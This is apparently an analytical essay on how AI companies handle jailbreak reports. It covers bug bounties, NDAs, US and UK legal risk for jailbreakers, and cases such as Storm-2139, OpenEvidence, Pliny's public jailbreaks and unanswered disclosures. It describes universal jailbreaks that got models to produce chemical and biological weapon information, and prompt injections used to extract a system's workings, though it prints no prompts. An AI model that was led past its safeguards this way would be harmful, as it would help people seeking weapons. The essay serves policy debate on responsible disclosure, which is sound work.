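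This doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement that its bounty found no universal jailbreak, because Hall never claims that the eleven were universal, and some may have unlocked only one kind of request. The fall from 130 to eleven is good news about known jailbreaks but weaker evidence about new ones, since a company can train its safeguards against methods that have been circulating for months. 0DIN also offers a scanner for testing models, so it has an interest in showing that even a well-defended model can be jailbroken.

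Third-party bounties appeal to people who find jailbreaks because a company that refuses to pay for them can't stop someone else from doing so. A hobbyist who finds a jailbreak in Google's Gemini can't claim a bounty from Google but might get one from 0DIN.

It is less clear what happens to the jailbreak afterwards. 0DIN says it rewards people who disclose responsibly, but Hall doesn't mention whether 0DIN had told Anthropic about the eleven jailbreaks before Fable 5's release. An outside buyer that tells the provider quickly does much the same job as the provider's own bounty. If the buyer mainly uses the jailbreak to sell testing services, the flaw may go unfixed for longer, and a catalog of working jailbreaks would tempt thieves.

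### Who decides what a jailbreak is worth

Much of the criticism of bounties is about how much control the provider keeps. The company writes the questions, grades the answers and decides on partial awards. It also has a reason to grade low, because a serious jailbreak is embarrassing. When a hacker announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 soon after its launch, Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic may well have been right, but a tester bound by an NDA like OpenAI's couldn't show the prompt and the answers to anyone who might settle such a dispute.

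Anthropic's February 2025 contest shows one way to reduce the problem. The company had published criteria, explained why it judged that two entries weren't universal, reported its grader's mistakes and paid the people who fell short. OpenAI's public terms for GPT-5.5 don't say how detailed an answer must be to count.

Anthropic could base bounties on something like its draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, but it would need to change the scale first. The draft rates a jailbreak as less severe if its finder keeps it confidential. That makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but if bounties rose with the score, people would earn more for a jailbreak they had already leaked than for one they had kept confidential.

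Another complaint is that bounty programs are too short and cover too few products. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* points out that Anthropic's May 2025 round was open for only about a week, and that the GPT-5.5 round was limited to one product. Someone who found a universal jailbreak in ordinary ChatGPT couldn't enter it for the GPT-5.5 prize. However, Anthropic opened another invite-only program, on Claude Opus 4, four days after the May round closed. OpenAI partly answered the complaint in July 2026 by making its program permanent.

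The post also asks whether the companies pay enough people. When its author checked OpenAI's public safety program, it had rewarded six reports in total, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The author thinks the most likely reason is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejects, so outsiders can't rule out that it was being stingy. The public program excludes jailbreaks, so these figures are only limited evidence of how the private one works.

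The companies have decent reasons for some of these limits. Anthropic says it keeps its bounties invite-only so that it can answer submissions promptly and give feedback. An open program would also attract many reports about rude language, and many of the more serious reports would probably be variations on the same few tricks, since 130 known jailbreaks work on a single model. Secrecy is also easy to defend when the finding is a prompt that produces instructions for a biological weapon, or when testers are attacking safeguards that aren't public yet. It is harder to defend once the company has fixed the flaw, or when the secrecy covers how the company treated the person who reported it.

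A more basic worry is that a bounty pays people to practice breaking safeguards. Almost all of the 339 participants in Anthropic's demo won nothing, but they gained up to a week's experience and kept whatever half-working methods they had found. Some of that may have been useful against other models. Vetting applicants reduces the risk, as does running the tests on a separate platform, where nobody will mistake them for real misuse. Anthropic didn't vet participants in the February demo and hasn't reported any harm from it. Inie and colleagues found in interviews that plenty of people attack models for fun, so the prize probably redirected some effort that would have happened anyway.

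### Why a bounty does little for someone identified afterwards

Suppose OpenAI discovers from its logs that a hobbyist has used their own account to find a universal jailbreak. The biology bounty has little to offer them, because they hadn't applied or signed the NDA and may have tested a product outside the bounty's scope. They have also broken the rule against unsolicited safety testing. If OpenAI has banned them, they may not even be able to apply now, because applicants need an existing ChatGPT account.

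People who find a jailbreak by accident are even less likely to qualify, because they will usually have one prompt that gets one answer rather than a full set. Someone who has already posted a jailbreak may not qualify either, because Anthropic's 2024 and current offers are for new techniques.

Anthropic does accept reports from people outside its bounty. In May 2025 it began taking reports of universal jailbreaks that people had seen on public forums, if the jailbreaks produced information about biological threats. People could report jailbreaks they hadn't found themselves. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, the form included a test question, and Anthropic promised to reply within seven days if the jailbreak worked but didn't explicitly promise money. Its newer HackerOne program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 doesn't advertise payment either.

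On December 5, 2026, the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr reported one researcher's account that Anthropic doesn't answer emails about its models' flaws. In July, the researcher and colleagues at CERT had described several ways around Claude's safeguards, and the researcher said that a jailbreak still worked.

A provider could still choose to pay someone after the fact. Anthropic gave two people in its public contest prizes it had never promised, and OpenAI made its November increase in software bounties retroactive, paying the difference to anyone who had received a reward at a lower rate in the previous 30 days. In both cases, the people had entered through the company's own program. If a provider instead finds someone's jailbreak in its logs, both payment and whether that person keeps their account depend on the provider's goodwill.

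## When can a provider take a jailbreaker to court?

A provider can also sue someone over a jailbreak, or ask prosecutors to charge them. Nobody seems to have been sued or charged merely for jailbreaking a model through their own account. The best-known lawsuit, Microsoft's against the Storm-2139 network, involves stolen keys and an alleged business selling access, as well as bypassed safeguards.

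*A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) covers several areas of US law. The most relevant to jailbreaks are contract law, the federal anti-hacking law and a copyright rule about bypassing digital locks.

### Breach of the terms of service

Anyone who opens an account agrees to the provider's rules, so jailbreaking a model is usually a breach of contract. The provider could often prove the breach from its logs, but it would also have to show what the breach cost it, because courts in contract cases generally award money to make up for a loss, not to punish.

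Suppose a hobbyist gets a chatbot to write something it should have refused and posts a screenshot. The company is embarrassed and spends some staff time on a fix, but it would struggle to show a large financial loss. It would probably spend more on lawyers than it won, and the case would draw attention to the jailbreak. A judge could order the hobbyist to stop, but a ban costs less and takes effect immediately.

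Contract law is also hard to use against some abusers, since someone using a stolen key may never have agreed to the terms. But a bounty participant who publishes a jailbreak has broken a specific written promise made under their own name. OpenAI's NDA may therefore give it a stronger contract case against a tester it invited than against a criminal it doesn't know.

Companies may come to rely more on contract claims. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) notes that these claims have begun to take the place of anti-hacking claims as courts narrow the anti-hacking law.

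### Can a prompt be unauthorized access?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) dates from the 1980s. Only about 2,000 computers were connected to the internet in 1986, according to *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025), from the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). The act's main provision makes it illegal to intentionally access a computer "without authorization," or to "exceed authorized access," and obtain information by doing so. It covers almost any computer on the internet. A company can also sue under the act, typically by showing a loss of at least $5,000.

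The Supreme Court narrowed the act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had searched a police database to sell the information, but he was allowed to use the database, so the Court decided that he hadn't violated the act. It asked whether the "gates" to the information were up or down for that user. Under this test, people violate the act if they get information from an area of a system that is off limits to them, but not if they only use their permitted access for a forbidden purpose.

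This may protect jailbreakers, because a ChatGPT customer is allowed to type prompts into ChatGPT, and a rule against certain prompts looks like a rule about purpose. But the most detailed analysis, *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, 2024), which uses the term "direct prompt injection" for attacks that include jailbreaks, finds support for two different readings in the Court's opinion.

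According to some passages, people exceed their access only if they *enter* a part of the computer where they aren't allowed. By that standard, jailbreakers haven't broken into anything, because they only type into the prompt box. Albert and colleagues compare them to a thief who talks through a closed door and tricks someone inside into revealing a secret.

Under other passages of the act, obtaining information from an off-limits area is enough for a violation, even if the person reaches it through an area they are allowed to use. If a court treated the model as a separate area behind a safety filter, a jailbreak could violate the act. The three lawyers and researchers think there is a reasonable case for this but say the law is uncertain.

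Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argued that some forms of prompt injection may violate federal law. But *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) calls it "a stretch" to treat such prompting as hacking, because the person only asks questions that the model turns out to answer, and doesn't fake a password or bypass restrictions in the code.

For most jailbreaks, the skeptics probably have the better argument. The act is easiest to apply when someone extracts confidential training data, which existed before the prompt. When a jailbroken model explains how to make a poison, it writes new text that is hard to trace to a particular forbidden file or folder. Oddly, this means that someone who extracts a chatbot's hidden instructions may face more legal risk than someone who gets dangerous chemistry out of it.

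However, the point about code restrictions has weakened since 2024, because providers now often use classifiers as well. Getting past a classifier looks more like getting past a barrier.

Good intentions wouldn't help much if a court decided that a jailbreak was unauthorized access. Albert and colleagues explain that the act requires only that the person meant to gain access, so a researcher without permission would be as liable as an abuser.

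A company suing under the act would also have to prove its loss. Loss includes the cost of responding to an offense, and training a new classifier would easily cost more than the required minimum of $5,000. But a defendant could reply that the safeguard was already faulty and the company would have had to repair it anyway. In *Van Buren*, the Court also suggested that losses must come from technological harm, which would exclude bad publicity. A separate part of the act covers commands that damage a computer, but courts generally don't count disclosing information as damage.

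### Returning after a ban

The law is much clearer for someone with no right to use the model at all. Albert and colleagues think that person would almost certainly be liable if they used a prompt to extract information. A ban could matter in a later court case because the provider has told the user that they no longer have permission.

Amazon sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter telling it to keep its AI browser's shopping assistant off Amazon's site, but Perplexity carried on. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered it to stop. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had violated the CFAA by continuing after the letter. By the same reasoning, an AI company could withdraw a jailbreaker's access by letter and sue if they opened another account.

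The Ninth Circuit, an appeals court, threw out the order on August 4. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the decision depended on what counts as access. Masnick's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) explains that the judges saw the assistant as a tool and the customer using it as the person who accessed Amazon.

A banned jailbreaker who types their own prompts couldn't use that defense, because they are plainly the person gaining access. But the ruling may help people whose accounts are still open. The judges quoted a line from *Van Buren* that describes access as "the act of entering a computer system itself or a particular part" of one, which fits the reading that favors jailbreakers. The case wasn't about prompts, so this is only a hint.

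### The OpenEvidence lawsuits

OpenEvidence, whose AI system answers medical questions, filed three lawsuits against competitors in 2025 that are the closest thing to a lawsuit over prompting. In February it sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian company. Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025) reported the accusation that Pathway used "dozens" of prompt injections to make the system reveal how it worked. Pathway allegedly gained access by posing as a medical provider in Pensacola, Florida.

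OpenEvidence sued under the CFAA, the digital-locks rule and contract law, and also alleged trade secret theft and unfair competition. Its lead lawyer called prompt injection one of the "most dangerous forms of cyberattack" against AI, according to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*.

Pathway Medical (2025) replied that the CFAA doesn't apply to public websites and that OpenEvidence hadn't made a proper case for breach of its terms. According to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*, Pathway also argued that sending prompts through a public interface was lawful reverse engineering. It accused OpenEvidence in turn of opening accounts on Pathway's platform under false pretenses.

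The judge never ruled on any of this. OpenEvidence dropped the case in October 2025 after Doximity, another company it was suing, bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) says OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity. OpenEvidence settled with the third company, Veracity Health, about a week after dropping the Pathway case. In September, Doximity had asked the court to dismiss the case against it, and the two sides were still litigating in late November, according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*.

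These cases suggest that a company is more likely to sue over prompts when a competitor may be copying its product. It would have much less reason to sue a hobbyist who uses their real name and isn't building a rival product.

### The rule on digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing technology that controls access to a copyrighted work. It doesn't clearly apply to jailbreaks, because a filter that stops a model from describing a nerve agent isn't meant to protect copyright.

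Researchers still worried about the rule. Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions from it, and in 2024 these included one for research on the trustworthiness of AI, such as testing models for bias. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), which campaigns for legal protection of security research, supported the exemption, as did a group of academics and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency. The Council cited the many signatures on an open letter as evidence that legal uncertainty was likely to put researchers off.

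Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Copyright Office, recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress followed her advice in October 2024. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* reports that there was too little evidence that section 1201 had significantly deterred researchers. Perlmutter also thought the researchers' problems came from the companies' control over their platforms, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. If a company closes a researcher's account, for instance, a copyright exemption won't reopen it.

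The Copyright Office's refusal to exempt AI security research from section 1201 helped researchers in one respect. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Office said that neither using jailbreak prompts nor creating new accounts by itself violates the section. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson of the Office as saying of the research that "it simply is not within the scope of 1201." A court could disagree with the Office, but a provider would have to explain why the court should.

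The Office was interpreting only section 1201, so someone who opens a new account after a ban may still be breaching their contract and possibly violating the CFAA.

A ruling in December 2025 also makes section 1201 harder to use against jailbreakers. In *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, news publishers accused OpenAI of ignoring robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website automated programs should leave alone. Judge Stein decided that this didn't count as bypassing a digital lock (Sookman, 2025). OpenAI would now find it awkward to argue that a user bypasses a lock by getting a chatbot to ignore its written instructions. The ruling doesn't settle the matter for every safeguard, because a classifier that stops an answer from appearing is more like a lock than robots.txt is.

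The next round of exemptions is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets a deadline of December 7, 2026, for supporters' first comments and February 22, 2027, for opponents'. The Office has grouped the proposals for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, but it is unclear from its summary whether any of them concerns AI research. It plans to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which it will consider from scratch. The existing exemption for ordinary security research should therefore continue until 2030.

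### What federal prosecutors have promised

Since May 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy of not bringing CFAA charges over good-faith security research. It defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability," in a way meant to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the results mainly to make that kind of product or service safer.

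The policy still appears to be in force. In August 2025, EFF counted changes in federal policy among recent improvements, and the department doesn't seem to have announced a reversal since. But the department could drop the policy at any time without asking Congress.

The policy doesn't clearly cover AI safety testing. An AI agent that leaks a customer's files when it reads a hidden message has a security flaw in the usual sense, but it is less clear that a chatbot has one if it will write racist jokes or explain how to grow a pathogen. In 2024 the department said it was revising a separate framework on vulnerability reporting to encourage AI red teaming, according to Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming*. That suggests officials thought the existing guidance left some doubt.

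A less well-known part of the policy may protect many jailbreakers better. Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022) explains that prosecutors will also decline most cases in which someone only exceeded what a contract allowed. A hobbyist who jailbreaks a chatbot through their own account fits that description reasonably well, even if they did it for fun.

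Neither promise covers extortion, such as threatening to publish a jailbreak unless the company pays. Alston & Bird's *DOJ Issues New Policy on CFAA Prosecutions* quotes the DOJ policy's warning that claiming to do research "is not a free pass." The policy applies only to federal prosecutors, so states can still bring charges under their own laws and AI companies can still sue.

### Reform in Britain

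Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes unauthorized access to a computer a crime. The government introduced it partly because a technology journalist had hacked into systems at BT, the phone company, according to Computer Weekly. Many British security professionals say the law could make them criminals, because they sometimes need to access a computer without explicit permission.

A British security minister promised to change this by creating a statutory defense for researchers who "spot and share vulnerabilities," provided they meet certain safeguards. In May 2026 the government included reform of the Computer Misuse Act in its plans for a National Security Bill. The CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act* called this a turning point. But Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, told The Record that the proposal was "much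 narrower" than researchers had hoped.

A defense written into law would be harder to withdraw than the Justice Department's policy, and judges would have to apply it. But it would help a jailbreaker only if courts treated a failed AI safeguard as a vulnerability, which isn't certain. The minister's promise was about prosecution, so an AI company might still be able to sue for breach of contract.

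### Microsoft against Storm-2139

In December 2024, Microsoft filed its case against ten unidentified people under seal in a federal court in Virginia. The court made the complaint public in mid-January 2025, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*.

The group is accused of using API keys it had scraped to run an image-generation service and of selling access to it. ChannelE2E's *Microsoft Sues Hackers Over Alleged Use Of Breached Azure OpenAI Services* adds that the defendants had a software tool for working out which phrases Microsoft and OpenAI flagged.

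Seven of the ten original defendants were customers of the service and weren't accused of running it, according to an Ars Technica report that a reader quoted in a comment on Schneier (2025), *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme*.

The court issued a temporary restraining order, and Microsoft seized a website that the group used. The seizure targeted the service itself, unlike a ban on the stolen keys. Some members of the group responded by posting personal information about Microsoft's lawyers online, Information Security Buzz reported.

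On February 27, 2025, Microsoft named four people it accused of developing the tools: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but kept their names private, according to Candid.Technology's *Microsoft starts naming miscreants in its AI service abuse lawsuits*. No judgment or criminal charges seem to have become public since then, so the claims against the four are still allegations.

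The stolen keys made this a much easier case to bring than one about jailbreaking alone. Nobody in the group had permission to use the customers' accounts, so Microsoft didn't need to persuade a judge that a prompt can count as unauthorized access. The customers whose keys were stolen were victims too, and the alleged sales make it hard for the defendants to argue that they were doing research.

Microsoft would have had a good case over the keys even if the group had never bypassed a safety filter. If its members had paid for their own accounts and only bypassed the filters, Microsoft would have been left with a contract claim and an untested argument about the CFAA. It might still have sued over the sexual images of celebrities, but that case would have been about how people used the jailbreak.

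### The actual risk and the feared one

The risk of a lawsuit looks small for someone who jailbreaks a model through their own account and reports or publishes the method. It is much higher for people who use stolen keys or lie about who they are to get access. The risk for someone who returns after a written ban is probably somewhere in between.

Many researchers still fear legal action. In 2024, 23 AI experts called for legal protection for good-faith testing, and more than 350 others later signed an open letter supporting the idea. CyberScoop quotes a warning that it is dangerous for everyone "when people are reluctant to do testing of AI systems."

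Researchers have some reason to worry about being sued. In February 2024, OpenAI told a court that the New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT with "deceptive prompts" to build its copyright case. OpenAI was the defendant and wasn't suing the newspaper for hacking, but a researcher could easily imagine facing the same accusation. Companies in other industries have sued individual tinkerers, as Sony did when George Hotz broke the PlayStation 3's protections.

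The lack of lawsuits should also reassure researchers only a little, because a company can frighten someone without suing. A letter from its lawyers may be enough to make a student delete a paper, and the public would probably never hear about it. Even a researcher confident of winning might not be able to afford the defense, and a university's lawyers may stop a project over a small risk of a lawsuit.

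## What makes a discoverer report privately instead of publishing?

Someone who fears a ban or a lawyer's letter can avoid both by telling nobody about the jailbreak. Reporting means giving the provider a name and usually admitting to breaking its rules. Publishing may feel only slightly riskier than reporting, especially under a pseudonym, and it brings more attention. A provider that wants private reports has to make reporting more attractive than publishing or staying silent.

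### A rough calculation

A discoverer who thought only about their own interests might compare the three choices like this:

- Reporting is worth (chance of acceptance × bounty) + credit − (chance of sanction × loss) − value of publication given up.
- Publishing is worth attention − (chance of sanction × loss).
- Silence is worth 0.

Acceptance here means that the provider agrees the jailbreak meets its criteria and pays the bounty. A sanction could be a ban or a lawsuit. The value of publication given up is what the discoverer loses by signing an NDA. Someone who stays silent without signing one can still write a paper about the jailbreak next year or mention it in a job interview.

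As an example with invented numbers, suppose the bounty is $25,000 and the discoverer thinks they have a 10% chance of getting it. Credit is worth $500 to them, a sanction would cost them $10,000, and the NDA costs them $3,000. They put the risk of a sanction at 20% if they report and 30% if they publish. The attention from publishing is worth $4,000 to them.

Reporting then comes to $2,500 + $500 − $2,000 − $3,000, or −$2,000. Publishing comes to $4,000 − $3,000, or $1,000, so the discoverer publishes. The provider could change its terms in several ways:

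| Terms | Reporting | Publishing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original terms | −$2,000 | $1,000 | Publish |
| Bounty doubled to $50,000 | $500 | $1,000 | Publish |
| No sanction risk for reporters | $0 | $1,000 | Publish |
| NDA cost cut to $500 | $500 | $1,000 | Publish |
| No sanction risk for reporters and NDA cost cut to $500 | $2,500 | $1,000 | Report |
| Publisher's sanction risk raised to 50% | −$2,000 | −$1,000 | Stay silent |

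Doubling the bounty, as OpenAI did in July 2026, does little here, because an extra dollar of prize money is worth only ten cents to someone with a 10% chance of winning it. The bounty would have to exceed $55,000 before this person reported. Raising the chance of acceptance from 10% to just over 22% would have the same effect. A provider might achieve that by publishing its grading criteria, so that people could tell beforehand whether their jailbreak would qualify.

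Shielding discoverers from sanctions when they report and loosening the NDA together make private reporting worth $4,500 more to them, without increasing the prize. Neither change is enough by itself.

If all the provider does is get tougher on people who publish, this discoverer says nothing. The provider may prefer that for a while, since people can't copy a jailbreak that hasn't been posted. But the provider doesn't learn about the flaw, and someone else may find it.

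Tougher treatment of people who publish can help if the terms for reporting are already decent. Someone with a large following, who values the attention at $8,000, would still publish under the improved terms in the table, because publishing is worth $5,000 to them and reporting only $2,500. If the risk of a sanction for publishing rose to 60%, publishing would be worth only $2,000 to them and they would report instead.

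These probabilities are the discoverer's own guesses. Someone who has read about @log4j's mistaken ban may put the chance of being banned for reporting at 20%, even if the provider has never banned anyone for it. A provider therefore benefits more from leaving reporters alone if it promises to do so.

### Conscience, ideology and other buyers

The calculation leaves out conscience. Some people will report at a loss because they don't want to help anyone build a weapon. Conscience can also lead someone to publish, if they have reported a dangerous flaw and believe the provider is doing nothing about it.

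It also leaves out ideology. A person who thinks safeguards are pointless, or wrong in principle, doesn't see a repaired safeguard as a benefit. A bounty won't reliably persuade that person to report privately, although money does motivate some people with strong opinions.

A discoverer could also sell the jailbreak or use it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has written that a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on a black market if there are no legitimate and well-paid ways to report it. Paid reporting could plausibly prevent a sale by someone who mainly wants money. It is less likely to persuade someone like Trim, the criminal in Mascellino's report who built a business on jailbroken Claude models. He could presumably hope for repeat customers, whereas a bounty pays once and the provider then fixes the flaw.

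It is hard to tell how many hobbyists ever get an offer for a jailbreak. In 2024, VentureBeat asked Pliny, the best-known jailbreaker, whether governments or private contractors had tried to buy any, and Pliny answered, "I don't believe so!" If nobody was approaching Pliny, the market for freelance work was probably small then. Models have since become much more useful to criminals, so jailbreaks are probably worth more now.

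A discoverer can also legally sell a finding to a third party such as 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty program, and still see it published eventually. 0DIN (2026) lists a low-severity jailbreak of Grok 2 and Grok 3 that was reported on July 21, 2025, and made public on July 10, 2026. That wait of almost a year is longer than the few months traditional in software security, but a discoverer who expects publication in a year gives up much less than one who promises never to publish.

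### Why Pliny usually publishes

Pliny would score high on attention and ideology. In the 2024 VentureBeat interview, they said they hoped jailbreaks would show people what AI can really do and convince companies that guardrails are "relatively fruitless endeavors." They also called publishing jailbreak techniques a public service and said jailbreakers were in a way doing the companies' job for them.

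These two arguments partly conflict. If guardrails are futile, there is little point in helping companies repair them. But both arguments favor publication, because a private report wouldn't convince the public of anything.

Pliny has also lost little by publishing. They said in 2024 that people at AI companies had been "quite impressed" with their work, and the public jailbreaks probably helped Pliny win paid red-teaming contracts. OpenAI quickly reversed Pliny's one known ban.

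A cash reward doesn't always persuade a discoverer to report privately. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone could download, and opened a $500,000 challenge for people who found new risks in them. Pliny announced a jailbreak on X almost immediately instead of submitting it privately, according to Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025). Posting publicly was certain to bring attention that day, while a share of the prize money was uncertain and would have taken time.

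This case is a little unusual because OpenAI can't fix downloaded copies of a model or ban anyone from using them. A private report would therefore have protected fewer people than usual, and anyone who published the jailbreak had less to fear. But Pliny had treated GPT-4o the same way, and OpenAI runs that model on its own servers.

In July 2026, however, Pliny, a committed publisher, claimed to have a universal jailbreak but withheld it. The calculation above doesn't include this option of announcing a jailbreak without posting it. Doing so can attract a good deal of attention while giving abusers nothing to copy. But outsiders can't check the claim, and the provider can't repair the flaw unless somebody also sends it the prompt.

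### Barton-Cooper's email to xAI

Rich Barton-Cooper had different motives and a much less satisfying experience. He found his jailbreak by accident in 2025, while working on a tool that produced test data for research on monitoring AI agents. On September 9 he began to wonder whether somebody could misuse part of it. Within about three hours he had a universal jailbreak that worked reliably on one model, and within days he had confirmed it worked on three of the four leading models. He had been planning to release the code publicly.

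He started contacting the affected companies that month. In October he sent xAI, now called SpaceXAI, his evidence about a chemical weapon and got only an automated reply. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, he had used the email address the company gives for reporting problems with its models.

He had almost nothing to gain from reporting. xAI's bounty program excluded problems with its models, and he could hardly expect credit from a company that didn't answer. He also risked a penalty, because he had sent the company evidence that he had broken its rules. He evidently reported out of conscience, and a provider can't count on everyone to do the same.

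xAI may have acted on Barton-Cooper's email even though it didn't reply, since newer Grok models resisted the jailbreak much better when he tested them. If so, the company got his help for free but did nothing to encourage other researchers to report, because they have heard only that he got no answer.

He had mixed results with other companies. Some fixed the problem, while others kept releasing new models without fixing it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that in their experience they needed personal contacts on the right teams to get a finding noticed. A hobbyist who finds the same jailbreak is unlikely to know anyone on those teams.

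Barton-Cooper eventually published as well, but held back the prompt. He reported how often the jailbreak worked on 23 models from seven companies, described its ingredients in general terms, and offered the details to affected companies and government safety institutes.

### Publishing after getting no answer

Other people say they went public because a company had stopped responding. *Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude* (AIM-Nelson, 2026) gives an unusually detailed timeline of one such case. On February 17, 2026, the reporter told Anthropic about what they described as a universal jailbreak. Ten days later they received two templated messages, sixteen minutes apart. The first thanked them for "feedback and thoughtful suggestions," and the second said the matter had gone to a security team.

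Nothing of substance followed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16, and three days later the reporter wrote again to say the new model had the same flaw. By the time they published, 94 days after the first report, they had tried six channels at Anthropic and eight American regulators and oversight bodies. They had received no response from one of the six, the address that Anthropic's automated replies give for model safety problems.

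This is only the reporter's account, and outsiders can't easily check it because AIM-Nelson offers to verify the technical claims only for Anthropic and official bodies. HackerOne, which handles reports for Anthropic, dismissed two of AIM-Nelson's reports, so Anthropic may have concluded that there was no serious flaw. If so, a short explanation might have saved both sides some trouble. The reporter might have disagreed and published anyway, but with a weaker complaint.

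This case is relevant to the fear of sanctions because Anthropic never restricted the reporter's account, even though the reporter had repeatedly got Claude to produce forbidden material and had told the company so. The reporter presents this as another of Anthropic's failures, but a ban would have looked like retaliation. Anthropic could have avoided both accusations by telling the reporter that it had seen the activity and was treating it as research.

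Another researcher says Anthropic did answer at first. According to iGuRu.gr, this person found seven jailbreaks that worked on various models, two of them on Claude, and Anthropic marked both of those as "resolved." A few days before the company's stock market debut in November 2026, the researcher tried one of them again with exactly the same prompts, and it worked. Anthropic did not answer the researcher's follow-up reports.

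Telling a researcher that a flaw is fixed when it isn't may do more damage than saying nothing, because the researcher can easily rerun the old prompt and will then have little reason to believe anything else the company says. Anthropic may have fixed the flaw and then accidentally reintroduced it with a newer model. A company could catch such mistakes by saving every reported jailbreak and retesting it before each release.

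Google's reporting process is perhaps the least inviting. The company prefers that people use the feedback buttons inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they could label an answer as unsafe but not explain how they had obtained it, and Google didn't confirm that it had received anything. Google argues that ordinary disclosure programs are a poor fit for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. The two researchers reply that defenders can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

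### Why a company might not reply

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies stay silent because they fear legal liability. A record that a company knew about a danger could later help victims prove negligence, so a lawyer might prefer that nobody acknowledge the report. As evidence of this concern, they cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in favor of a bill limiting liability for mass harm caused by advanced AI. OpenAI backed away from that position after a public backlash.

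This shows that OpenAI cared about being sued but doesn't explain why xAI failed to answer an email. The legal logic is also a bit shaky, because the email exists whether or not anybody replies, and a company that ignored a specific warning about chemical weapons might look worse in court than one that tried to fix the problem.

More of the silence may be due to safety teams being busy. A general inbox probably receives a lot of complaints about rude answers and a few from people who are plainly mistaken. A report of a universal jailbreak can easily sit unread among them, and the person who sent it can't tell whether the company is overworked or indifferent.

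### How NDAs change the choice

Bounty programs solve some of these problems, since they usually give participants a proper reporting channel and someone to grade their work. But participants have to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many jailbreakers prefer to post their findings on X.

Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them." When OpenAI announced its biology bounty for GPT-5.5, users of the technology forum Hacker News were mostly critical. One wrote that the work closely matched their interests but that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask."

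Forum comments are weak evidence of what people do. Anyone can say they would have entered a contest, and people who signed the NDA can't describe how it went. Still, an NDA clearly matters more to some people than to others. An academic may need the publication to get a job, while a contractor who mainly wants the prize may not mind. A bounty with a strict NDA will therefore tend to attract people who care more about money than publication, and it may miss some very good researchers.

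Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that some secrecy is necessary. They would let an NDA cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but the finder could describe the work in general terms once the company has fixed the flaw or a reasonable period has passed. They also want the finder to be free to tell governments and other affected companies.

Anthropic already offers something close to this, but without payment, for jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model that help with cyberattacks. Anyone can report one without signing an NDA. They can also warn other companies and publish after agreeing on a date with Anthropic.

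Under the invented numbers used earlier, such an offer could work even without a bounty. Suppose publishing after the repair is worth $3,000 to the discoverer, instead of the $4,000 it is worth today. Adding $500 of credit and subtracting $2,000 for the original 20% risk of a sanction makes reporting worth $1,500, which beats the net $1,000 from publishing immediately. For someone who wants recognition, permission to publish later may be worth more than a small chance at a large prize.

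Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than biological ones because it faced more pressure over the cyber ones after the US government reportedly prompted Fable 5's withdrawal in June 2026. They may be right, though Anthropic could also argue that many companies need to know about cyber flaws quickly, or that a leaked biology prompt could do more lasting harm. In either case, it could still disclose how long a repair took.

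### What private reporting does for everyone else

People other than the discoverer also have an interest in how quickly the provider fixes the jailbreak and who learns about it before then.

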